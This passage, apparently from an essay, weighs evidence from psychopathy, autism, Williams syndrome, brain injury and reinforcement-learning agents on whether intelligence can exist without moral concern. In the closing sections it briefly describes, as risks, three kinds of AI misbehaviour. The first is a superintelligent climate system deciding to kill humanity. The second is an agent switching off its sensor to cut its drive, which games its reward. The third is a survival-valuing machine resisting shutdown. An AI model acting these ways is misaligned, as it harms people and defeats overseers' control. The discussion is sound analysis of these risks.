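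Neil Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the hint made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers, and he notes that an intelligent person can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words. Such a person would be using "wrong" in something close to Hare's "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. Offenders with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy also did worse, as Blair's theory predicts. The result is good evidence that the offenders know what people will condemn. It is poor evidence that they see for themselves why those acts are wrong, because a paperclip maximizer could also pass such a test by learning how people use moral words.

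Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men who had committed no crime. In some dilemmas the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch that diverts a trolley away from five people and towards one. In others it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and their answers did not differ significantly. The psychopathic offenders showed no significant rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, during a stressful task, so their typical answers did not seem to depend on typical emotions.

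The title of the paper by Cima and colleagues makes a stronger claim than data from 14 men can support. A comparison between groups of 14 and 35 would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is very large for psychology. The researchers had IQ scores for just seven of the psychopathic offenders, and these averaged 82, so the study provides almost no evidence about highly intelligent people. The question used in the dilemmas, "Would you do it?", was also about choice rather than judgement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* treats the two separately and finds an effect only on choice. If that is right, the question Cima and colleagues used should have been more likely to reveal a difference than a question about judgement.

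Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples totalling 4,376 people. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but 0.03 in unpublished ones, so 0.14 may be too high. In moral dilemmas, "atypical" judgement meant a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several. Many conscientious people are also willing to do this, so some of the correlation may not reflect a moral deficit.

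Marshall and colleagues separately analyzed questionnaires about which considerations people find relevant to right and wrong. People with stronger psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether someone gets hurt ($r = -0.26$). This correlation is nearly twice the size of the main result, and the weight people give to harm seems to reflect concern more than knowledge.

People high in psychopathy may still have gaps in their moral knowledge. *Beyond Trolleyology* asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others in both their own standards and their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas miss the problem because they test abstract principles. It found that psychopathic traits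 affected judgements when the harm was emotional distress. A person could learn from others that killing is wrong, but might need some empathy to notice that a joke has frightened someone.

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks, contrary to the popular picture of psychopaths as brilliant readers of minds. The impairment was larger for the interpersonal and emotional traits than for the antisocial ones. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two other meta-analyses that found deficits in both sharing and identifying others' feelings, with slightly larger deficits in sharing.

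Some of this may be a failure to use an ability rather than a lack of it. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers reported in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018) that psychopathic prisoners could work out what another person saw when the task required it. When the task didn't require it, the other person's viewpoint interfered less with their answers than with those of other prisoners. Someone who doesn't care what others think has less reason to keep track of it. The second laboratory scientist, which knows exactly what the chemist believes and doesn't care, is therefore a purer case of understanding without concern than most of the people it resembles.

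### Autism and other people's beliefs

In the best-known test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally will look in the basket. Similarly, a chemist whose rack is rearranged during lunch will come back with a false belief about where things are.

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave children this test in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). Only 4 of 20 autistic children passed, compared with 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome. The autistic children had higher average mental ages than the children with Down syndrome, so low general ability could not explain the difference.

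But many autistic people pass false-belief tests. Francesca Happé found in 1995 that autistic children had an even chance of passing once their verbal ability matched that of a typical nine-year-old. Other children had the same chance at about four. Autistic adults with an average or high IQ usually pass, so researchers turned to subtler tests. In one, participants choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. Baron-Cohen and colleagues reported in 2001 that 15 autistic adults with an average IQ of 115 averaged 21.9 out of 36, while a general population sample averaged 26.2.

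Baron-Cohen and colleagues also tested three extremely able autistic people: a mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist. The mathematician had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. All three did poorly on a test of reading people's eyes in photographs but very well on questions about physical causes. They are probably the closest human counterparts to the first laboratory scientist, but the resemblance is limited. The eyes test requires vocabulary and skill with emotions, and *Theory of mind is not theory of emotion* (2016) found that difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, which is common but not universal in autism, explained low scores better than autism did. Someone who scores poorly on the test may also still be able to work out what a colleague believes.

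Some intelligent people may pass tests of social understanding by deliberate reasoning, while others do so without trying. In *Mindblind Eyes* (2009), Atsushi Senju and colleagues tracked the eyes of adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for autistic people without language delay. They reported that these adults answered false-belief questions correctly but did not spontaneously look towards the place where a mistaken person would search. The finding is uncertain because later researchers have had trouble reproducing such spontaneous looking even in typical adults.

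### Moral concern in autism, and misunderstanding in both directions

In 1996, Blair used his test to see whether autistic children distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones, such as talking in class. They did, including the children who failed false-belief tests. Children apparently do not need to be able to tell what someone else believes to make this distinction.

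*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Alice Jones and colleagues, 2010) compared autism and psychopathic traits in a study of 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less concern for victims of aggression than comparison boys did, but did not differ significantly from them in working out what others were thinking. Autistic boys had difficulty working out what others were thinking, but reported as much concern for victims as the comparison boys did. This is a double dissociation between theory of mind and moral concern, though reporting concern is not the same as helping someone.

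Weak theory of mind can affect moral judgement. If a woman puts poison in a friend's coffee because the jar was labelled "sugar", most people largely excuse her. *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran and colleagues, 2011) found that autistic adults who passed ordinary false-belief tests gave less weight to such innocent intentions and so blamed the woman more than others did. They cared about the victim and knew that poisoning is wrong.

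Almost all of this research measures how well autistic people understand non-autistic people. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that the misunderstanding is mutual and called it the "double empathy problem". When two people experience the world very differently, each will struggle to read the other, but psychologists have described the result as a deficit in only one of them. Some direct evidence comes from *Interaction takes two* (2016), in which Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked people to move triangles to express mental states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising what autistic people's triangles meant than what non-autistic people's did.

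Other evidence is mixed. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along chains of eight. All-autistic chains kept as much detail as all-non-autistic chains, while mixed chains lost more. Their follow-up with 311 people, published in 2025, did not find this difference. The double empathy argument doesn't easily explain why young autistic children fail a question about a marble, since the question doesn't involve an autistic person's mind. The argument is stronger as a criticism of tests in which non-autistic judges decide what a face or gesture means.

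Milton's criticism also applies to social motivation. Observers may take a lack of eye contact for a lack of interest, but some autistic people avoid eye contact because it distracts or distresses them. Many autistic people also say they want friends and feel lonely. Autism is therefore weak evidence that high intelligence can exist without a wish for company.

### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome suggests that social motivation can be strong when general intelligence is low. The syndrome results from the loss of about 26 genes on one copy of chromosome 7 and occurs in roughly one in 7,500 births. Average IQ scores usually fall between 50 and 70, although individuals vary widely. Language tends to be a relative strength, while drawing or copying a pattern of blocks is often very hard. Many people with the syndrome look at faces for an unusually long time and readily approach strangers.

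Children with Williams syndrome may want company without being especially good at working out what other people believe. In *A componential view of theory of mind* (2000), Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan reported that these children did no better on false-belief tasks than children of similar ability who had other conditions. They tended to show more concern than other children, however, when an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee.

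Many adults with Williams syndrome are anxious, and many make friends easily but have difficulty keeping them. Trusting strangers also puts them at risk from people who understand them better than they understand those people. Strong social motivation gives someone a lot of practice with people, but that practice doesn't seem to be enough to develop good social understanding.

### Two networks in the brain

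The conditions differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which abilities depend on the same mechanisms. Brain imaging allows a more direct comparison. A scanner measures blood oxygen, which rises in regions where neurons have been active. In *People thinking about thinking people* (2003), Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher compared scans of people reading about false beliefs with scans of the same people reading about things such as a photograph that no longer matched the scene. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated representation apart from reality, so any extra activity during the belief stories should reflect something specific to minds. This extra activity appeared where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, behind and above each ear. Later studies added areas along the midline of the brain, and researchers now call the whole set the theory-of-mind network.

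Researchers locate the regions used for demanding general reasoning by comparing brain activity during hard and easy versions of a task. Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher did this in 2013 with seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. The harder versions raised activity in much the same frontal and parietal areas across tasks, which Duncan calls the *multiple-demand network*.

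Activity in a brain region during a task doesn't prove that the task requires that region, so researchers also study people with brain injuries. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2010) studied 80 patients with brain damage. Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network did worse on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, while the amount of damage elsewhere made little difference. Dana Samson and colleagues (2004) described three patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction who failed false-belief tasks, even when the tasks made few other demands.

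The second finding became less clear when Ian Apperly and colleagues, including Samson, found that patients with this kind of damage also failed the photograph version. The damage may therefore impair reasoning about outdated representations in general. Another patient, G.T., did well on theory-of-mind tests despite losing much of the middle of both frontal lobes, which is part of the theory-of-mind network. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower part of the same region, can also impair personal and moral decisions while leaving intelligence intact.

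Together, the scans and injuries make it unlikely that theory of mind is just general reasoning applied to people. They don't show that either network could develop properly without the other. Working out what a lawyer thinks a witness believes about the defendant surely requires both networks.

### Intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

People can overstate their concern for others, so economists pay them to make decisions instead of relying on what they say. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, asked whether groups of more intelligent people cooperate more. Students at the University of Warwick took a reasoning test and returned two days later to play games in anonymous pairs. In the main sessions, the researchers had sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them.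 Across all versions of the experiment, 792 students took part.

The central game was a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 units, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, the same pair continued with probability $\delta = 0.75$. Otherwise, everyone moved to a new partner.

At first, the groups cooperated about equally often, but by the end, cooperation had risen to 80–90% in the higher-scoring groups and was about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. Kindness doesn't seem to explain the difference. Proto and colleagues asked the students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and the answers did not differ significantly between groups. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, raised cooperation only for a while.

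The groups differed more in how consistently they followed a strategy. Students in the lower-scoring groups were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units but risked ending a profitable partnership. Proto and colleagues compare this to *goal neglect*, in which someone can state a rule but fails to follow it. Students in the higher-scoring groups punished defection at least as often as those in the lower-scoring groups. In a game where defecting brought no immediate gain, both sets of groups cooperated equally well.

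Cooperation also depended on the chance of meeting again. When the researchers lowered $\delta$ to 0.5, it was low in both groups in nearly all sessions. A short calculation shows why. Compare a cautious cooperator, who cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects, with a player who always defects. A pair can expect $\delta/(1-\delta)$ further rounds after the current one. Against a cautious cooperator, cooperating gains

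$$G = 23\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} - 2$$

more units than defecting, because mutual cooperation pays 23 more per later round and defecting pays 2 more now. Against a constant defector, it loses 13 in the first round. If a fraction $p$ of the players are cautious cooperators and the rest always defect, cooperating pays when

$$pG > 13(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{13}{13+G}.$$

With $\delta = 0.75$, $G$ is 67, and cooperating is more profitable than defecting if at least 16% of the others are cautious cooperators. With $\delta = 0.5$, $G$ falls to 21 and the threshold rises to 38%. The more intelligent students apparently cooperated when doing so was profitable and sustainable, as we would expect under reciprocity if players are selfish and think ahead.

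The experiment doesn't show that the higher-scoring players were selfish, and other games suggest that they might not be. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues in which people played a trust game once. Those with higher IQ scores entrusted more money to a stranger and, when a stranger had trusted them, returned more, even though returning money in a single anonymous game brings no later reward. But Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. All the Warwick players were university students, so the lower-scoring ones were probably still fairly intelligent.

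### Which capacities come apart

| Capacities | Evidence one way | Evidence the other way | Dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and theory of mind | Very able autistic adults with low scores on subtle tests | Children with Down syndrome who pass the false-belief test | Double, but partial |
| Intelligence and social motivation | Little good evidence | Williams syndrome | Single |
| Intelligence and moral concern | Strong psychopathic traits with a normal IQ | Children with Williams syndrome who respond to distress | Double |
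| Theory of mind and moral concern | Boys with psychopathic tendencies | Autistic boys | Double in boys, less clear in adults |
| Moral knowledge and moral concern | Psychopathic traits with mostly typical moral judgement | Autistic adults who blame people for accidents | Clear one way, partial the other |

The evidence that intelligence is separable from moral concern is the strongest, because the correlation between them is small across tens of thousands of people. The evidence that intelligence is separable from theory of mind is weaker in the most important case, where a person has no understanding of other minds at all. Psychologists have found highly intelligent people who are below average at reading others, but apparently none who lack this ability completely.

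Even a complete dissociation in a human adult would be weak evidence about a mind built without social faculties. People with these conditions mostly have the same brain structures as everyone else. *Similar brain activation during false belief tasks in a large sample of adults with and without autism* (2013) compared 31 autistic adults with 462 others and found no reliable difference in how the theory-of-mind network responded to stories about beliefs. The autistic mathematician also learned a language from his family and mathematics from teachers and books. A person with strong psychopathic traits may have gotten much of their moral knowledge from a lifetime of hearing what other people condemn.

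The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the closest thing to an experiment on growing up with less affection and company. Researchers randomly assigned young children in Romanian orphanages, where each carer looked after many children, either to foster families or to continued institutional care. Charles Nelson and colleagues reported in 2007 that, at four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81 and the others about 73. Children from the same city who had always lived with their families averaged about 109. The orphanages also lacked toys, conversation and varied surroundings, so the trial can't isolate the effect of affection or company. But it shows that a child's intelligence depends heavily on care from other people, even though the human brain evolved to reason.

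## Whether good judgement needs a body and emotions

An infant depends on other people because it has a body that can get cold, hungry or ill. Some researchers think that intelligence itself depends on having such a body. If they are right, nobody could build a generally intelligent machine that had nothing at stake and felt nothing. The neurologist Antonio Damasio supplied most of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

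1. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive. This requires *homeostasis*, the regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits.
2. Feelings such as hunger, pain and relief signal how well that regulation is going.
3. Good choices depend on these signals, which mark some options as promising and others as dangerous before anyone could reason through them all.
4. Concern for others extends the same system. If another person's pain is unpleasant to watch, the watcher has a motive to relieve it.
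5. A mind with no body and no feelings would therefore choose badly and care about nobody.

Scientists dispute even the second step. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes much the same circuits between brain and organs as Damasio but gives feelings no part in them, according to a review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*.

The conclusion also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that nothing could be generally intelligent without feelings rooted in a body, while the weak version is that human intelligence happens to work this way. Only the strong version rules out a highly intelligent machine without feelings, but studies of human patients can directly support only the weak one. *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Gomila and Müller, 2012) defines a cognitive system as one that learns from its own experience and uses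 this knowledge flexibly to achieve its goals. The definition allows for non-living systems because excluding them from the start would assume what has to be shown.

Even if the strong claim is true, a mind could still lack moral concern, because the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. An animal could use its own pain to guide its decisions and be indifferent to the pain of others. People with strong psychopathic traits also have bodies and feelings, but they tend to have little concern for other people.

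### The accountant who could not choose a restaurant

Damasio's patient EVR was a successful accountant, a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour that had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of his brain. His intelligence and memory remained above average, but *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he went through two divorces in two years and drifted from job to job.

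He also ignored his family's warnings and put all his savings into a business with a former coworker whom their company had fired, and he went bankrupt. He struggled with small decisions too. In the original case report, quoted in *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), EVR spent hours comparing restaurants' menus and seating plans and drove to each one to see how busy it was, but still could not choose.

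EVR seemed to know how people ought to behave. Patients injured as adults can usually solve social problems when an examiner describes the problems to them. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio calls EVR "Elliot" and describes him listing many sensible responses to an imaginary situation, then remarking that he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio explained such cases with the *somatic marker hypothesis* (*soma* is Greek for body). When a choice turns out badly, the brain links it to the unpleasant bodily reaction that followed. The next time the option comes up, some of that reaction returns as a marker that steers the person away, which leaves fewer options to think about. On this account, EVR had lost access to these markers, so had to compare every restaurant on its merits.

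Damasio's hypothesis does not depend entirely on a working body, because he allowed for an "as-if body loop", in which the brain simulates a bodily reaction instead of producing it. A simulated reaction can presumably mark an option as well as a real one, so a machine might need only the simulation. It would still need a way to learn which options to mark.

EVR is also not an example of a mind without emotion. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with this kind of damage still rate winning money as pleasant and still react to it physically. Their preferences vary more from one occasion to the next than other people's, but the effect is small and most of them make decisions readily. EVR's hours of indecision therefore seem unusual even among people with similar injuries.

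Brain damage can sometimes even improve decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) compared 17 patients who had damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex with 33 healthy people. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet money on it. Their previous bet was irrelevant to the next one, but it swayed healthy people more than it swayed the patients. The only patient with damage on both sides bet especially well. A betting game is a much simpler problem than choosing a business partner, but the result is some evidence against the view that rational choice in general depends on this region.

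### Damage in early childhood

EVR had 35 years to learn about right and wrong before his injury. In 1999, Damasio's group described two adults who had been injured as infants. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings. The two patients lied, stole and sometimes attacked people, and they neglected their own children, apparently without remorse.

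Both scored between the 25th and 75th percentiles on six parts of a standard intelligence test, so their intelligence was ordinary. But unlike EVR, they did badly on tests of moral reasoning. They treated moral dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do.

Damasio's group suggested that the injuries had disrupted learning from reward and punishment. A child who doesn't feel bad after a scolding may never learn what the scolding was for. If so, people may need feelings more to acquire moral knowledge than to keep it. But both patients also failed a puzzle with no moral content, in which discs are moved between pegs, so a general difficulty with planning may explain part of their behaviour.

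In *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009) looked for the same pattern in all seven patients on their register who had suffered prefrontal damage before about age five. Five had severe social impairments and broadly normal intelligence. A sixth had wider mental deficits as well as social impairments, and the seventh, a nine-year-old girl, functioned fairly well. None of the three adults could live independently. The psychologist who rated the patients' behaviour knew the purpose of the study, which could have influenced the ratings, but is unlikely to have simply imagined impairments this severe.

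These cases show a sharper split between intelligence, as ordinary tests measure it, and social competence than most of the evidence from psychopathy or autism, but none involves a highly intelligent person who grew up without moral feelings.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

To study EVR's problem in the laboratory, Damasio's group designed a card game. Each player starts with \$2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing what the decks contain. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the payoffs:

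| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$100 | five, from \$150 to \$350 | −\$250 |
| B | \$100 | one of \$1,250 | −\$250 |
| C | \$50 | five of \$50 | +\$250 |
| D | \$50 | one of \$250 | +\$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved from decks A and B to decks C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. To test whether these patients found large rewards irresistible or were unbothered by penalties, the researchers made a version in which the penalties came first and the rewards later. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, the patients still chose the worse decks, which suggests that they were insensitive to future consequences, whether rewards or penalties.

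The researchers also measured *skin conductance*, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a risky deck. The patients did not, although a loud noise made them sweat normally. In 1997, the group reported that healthy players began both to sweat this way and to choose well before they could explain which decks were better. This was the most striking evidence for somatic markers, because the body seemed to guide choices before conscious reasoning could.

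Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with more detailed questions. Players knew enough to choose well much earlier than the first study had suggested, and before the point at which it had found a difference in sweating. Conscious knowledge could therefore have guided their choices.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the critics had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They also pointed out that Maia and McClelland's players often knew the better strategy without following it. The hypothesis is about how people act on what they know, which is what EVR had difficulty doing. This is a good reply, but it gives up the most surprising part of the original result, that players' anticipatory sweating differed between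 good and bad decks before they had useful knowledge. When other researchers later measured sweating and asked detailed questions in the same experiment, they found no such early difference.

Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies of 1,364 healthy players. Across 15 of these studies, anticipatory sweating correlated with success at $r = 0.22$, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how well players did. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller still ($r = 0.10$, from eight studies). Both figures may be too high, because studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

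The order of the cards suggests another explanation for the patients' losses. The first eight cards in deck B win \$800 without a penalty, and the ninth loses \$1,250. Players then have to abandon a preference that has served them well, and people with ventromedial damage consistently have trouble with such reversals, even in simpler tasks. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer started so well. Patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. They may therefore have done badly in the original game because they were slow to change their minds, an explanation that doesn't require any theory about the body.

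### Mitchell's case against "pure" intelligence

In her 2019 newspaper article *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Melanie Mitchell rejects the idea that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack ordinary human sense. She discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system that has to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decides to eliminate the human population. Mitchell argues that values and social judgement would restrain such a machine, because general intelligence cannot exist without them. She thinks that emotions and "irrational" biases might be part of what makes people generally intelligent, but admits that she can't prove it.

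In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) also noted that the brain's systems for thinking have rich connections with those for sensing and moving, and that people talk about abstract things in bodily terms, as when they grasp an idea or feel down. She concluded that it is "not at all clear" that pure rationality can be separated from emotion and culture, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility.

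All this evidence is about humans, so it may not apply to other kinds of minds. Birds fly by flapping their wings, using a closely integrated system of bones, feathers and muscles, but aeroplanes fly without most of it. Mitchell's evidence makes the weak claim plausible but doesn't prove the strong one. But nobody had built anything like a general intelligence by 2021, so people who assumed that one could do without emotions had no example to support them, and it was reasonable to ask for one.

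Mitchell's argument also conflates common sense with concern. Russell's climate system could know that people would rather not die and still not care, like the second laboratory scientist. A machine could even have emotions, a sense of self and a good grasp of the social world and still be dangerous, as a talented dictator is.

### What disembodied systems can do

In a 2019 article, Mitchell predicted that generally intelligent AI, if it ever came, would take "many decades, if not centuries". In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, she accepts that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, written complex code and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. These systems have no body to maintain and, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing.

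She now objects that their intelligence is "jagged", meaning that they do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. In one test, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did worse. Mitchell thinks such errors show that these systems' models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours. She contrasts the systems with people, who have bodies and care about the consequences of their actions.

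This is a weaker claim than the one she made in 2019. An intelligence can be unlike ours and still be general, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue. It is also unclear whether having a body would prevent the mistake with the kiwis. Training on text that seldom includes irrelevant details would explain the mistake just as well. The test is also more than a year old, and language models have improved a lot since then.

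EVR's case is a better argument for Mitchell's side. He did very well on tests but ran his life very badly, so one might expect a mind that lacks somatic markers to score highly on a mathematics paper. The relevant comparison is with long, open-ended work, which requires deciding what matters and when to stop deliberating. Language models are less reliable at this than at well-defined problems. But they now complete software projects that involve many small choices and would take a skilled person a day or more, and they don't get stuck the way EVR did outside restaurants.

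Defenders of embodiment can also say that language models got their judgement from people with bodies, since the models learn what is relevant from human writing, as Heylighen argues. This is probably true, and it means that language models don't show that intelligence could have arisen without bodies anywhere in its history. But the strong claim is that the intelligent system itself must have a body and feelings, and a system that can learn what matters from human writing is a serious problem for that claim.

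Some version of the third step holds, because no agent can consider every option. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, has a network that estimates the chance of winning from a given position, so the program can ignore most moves. This estimate does much of what Damasio thought somatic markers do, but it comes from the results of past games, not from a body. Good judgement may require something that plays the role of feelings. AlphaGo Zero shows that a number unrelated to staying alive can play that role, though only in a board game.

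### Machines with something to lose

Other researchers have used the embodiment argument as a guide to designing machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed robots that must keep their own internal states within safe limits. They favoured soft materials full of sensors, which can register pressure and damage all over the body instead of at a few points. *Artificial consciousness* summarises their hope that such a machine would acquire its own source of motivation and a way to evaluate its behaviour, similar to feelings. It would then have its own goals, whereas today's robots have only those their designers assign.

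Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, extended the proposal to moral concern in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argued that work on artificial empathy had focused on recognising people's emotions and responding with the right expression, and that a machine with only those skills would resemble a sociopath. They wanted machines that are vulnerable to harm themselves and register harm to others in a similar way.

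Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a very simple version in simulation. One agent, the possessor, has food. Its partner has none and can do nothing. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. At each step, the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which does the same for the partner. It learns by reinforcement to reduce a quantity called its *drive*, which is larger when energy is low. In some versions, the partner's drive counts too:

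$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \quad w = 0.5.$$

Suppose that low energy adds 1 unit to an agent's own drive and that only the next step counts. When the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, eating the food leaves the partner low, which adds $w$ to the total. Passing the food lets the partner recover, but the possessor then has a 0.1 chance of running low, which adds 0.1 on average. Passing is therefore better if $w$ is greater than 0.1. When both are low, the total is $w$ if the possessor eats and 1 if it passes, so a possessor with $w = 0.5$ feeds itself first and its partner second. With $w = 0$, it always eats.

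The trained agents behaved much like this. Possessors that looked after only themselves hardly ever shared, and letting them observe the partner's energy made no difference, as the example of the second laboratory scientist would suggest. Possessors with the coupling but no view of the partner shared often and indiscriminately. Those with both shared more selectively, when the partner needed food. Understanding therefore improved the timing of help, but only concern led possessors to give it.

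The pattern held when the agents had to carry food across a grid. In one version, the possessor saw only an "expression" that a fixed formula generated from its partner's energy, not the energy itself. The same formula generated the possessor's own expressions, so the possessor could learn to decode those and then apply what it had learned to its partner. Pairs survived about 350 steps without coupling, about 2,150 with it, and 2,600–2,800 when the possessor also used its partner's state to choose its actions.

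This suggests that one advantage of having a body is that an agent can use its own states as a guide to someone else's. This works because both agents have the same formula. A robot with a low battery has much less in common with a hungry child, so what it learned from its own case might mislead it about the child.

### Would a vulnerable machine be kind or selfish?

A machine that must preserve itself has a reason to put itself first. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the uncoupled possessor was the kind of self-maintaining machine that Man and Damasio proposed, and it let its partner starve. In another of their environments, both agents could move, and either could run out of energy and need rescue. Uncoupled agents didn't learn to share there, even though sharing could have benefited both in the long run.

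Coupling only partly solves the problem. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) describes a similar agent that plans ahead. The coupling strength required depends heavily on the circumstances. In its default state, the agent switched from eating to passing only at a strength of about 0.91. Helping disappeared when Sanyal removed the coupling or scrambled the information about the partner. When the agents used energy faster, even coupled ones did not reliably rescue their partners. People in a famine may behave the same way, but a designer would presumably want a machine's concern to be most reliable in emergencies.

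The agents in these experiments also had no way to avoid the partner's signal. People who find suffering unpleasant sometimes help and sometimes avoid the person who is suffering. A more intelligent machine might discover that switching off a sensor reduces its drive with less effort than fetching food. To prevent this, its designers would have to give it a goal that concerns the partner's actual condition rather than its own reading of that condition, which is much harder to specify.

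Vulnerability probably contributes nothing to concern in these models. In the equation for $D$, only the second term produces helping, and the first term competes with it. An agent with just the second term would pass the food every time its partner needed it, although it would soon run out of energy itself. Yoshida and Man chose the value of $w$ by hand, and a designer could just as easily add such a term to a machine with no needs of its own. Needs also bring risks. A machine that places a high value on its own survival has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. If its feelings were real, it could also suffer, and *Artificial consciousness* reports a proposal to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 for that reason.

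## Artificial agents that learn from reward rather than from people

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go, and became better at chess than any person or earlier program. David Silver and colleagues (2018) reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

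For any position, its neural network produces a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then explores the more promising moves and spends a share $\pi_a$ of its effort on each. When the game ends with result $z$, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part falls as the predicted result gets closer to the real one. The second falls as the network's initial guesses about moves come to agree with the search. Nothing in the formula or the games refers to another person's beliefs or interests. Superhuman skill at chess therefore requires no theory of mind, social motivation, moral knowledge or moral concern.

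Chess is an unusually easy case, however. Both players can see the whole board, so the program can find the best reply without knowing what its opponent believes. The rules are exact, so it can practise on tens of millions of simulated games, and nobody disputes who won. A scientist running a laboratory has none of these advantages. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to play without being given the rules, but it still needed an enormous number of games with a clear score.

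Self-play also works less well when success depends on other people's cooperation. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command rival armies in Europe, and each needs support from rivals to make much progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, without human data, on versions of the game that allow no conversation. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the full game, it learned a way of playing that was poorly suited to games with agents that had learned from human play. A group can play Diplomacy in several stable ways, and the agent couldn't find out which one people use by practising against copies of itself.

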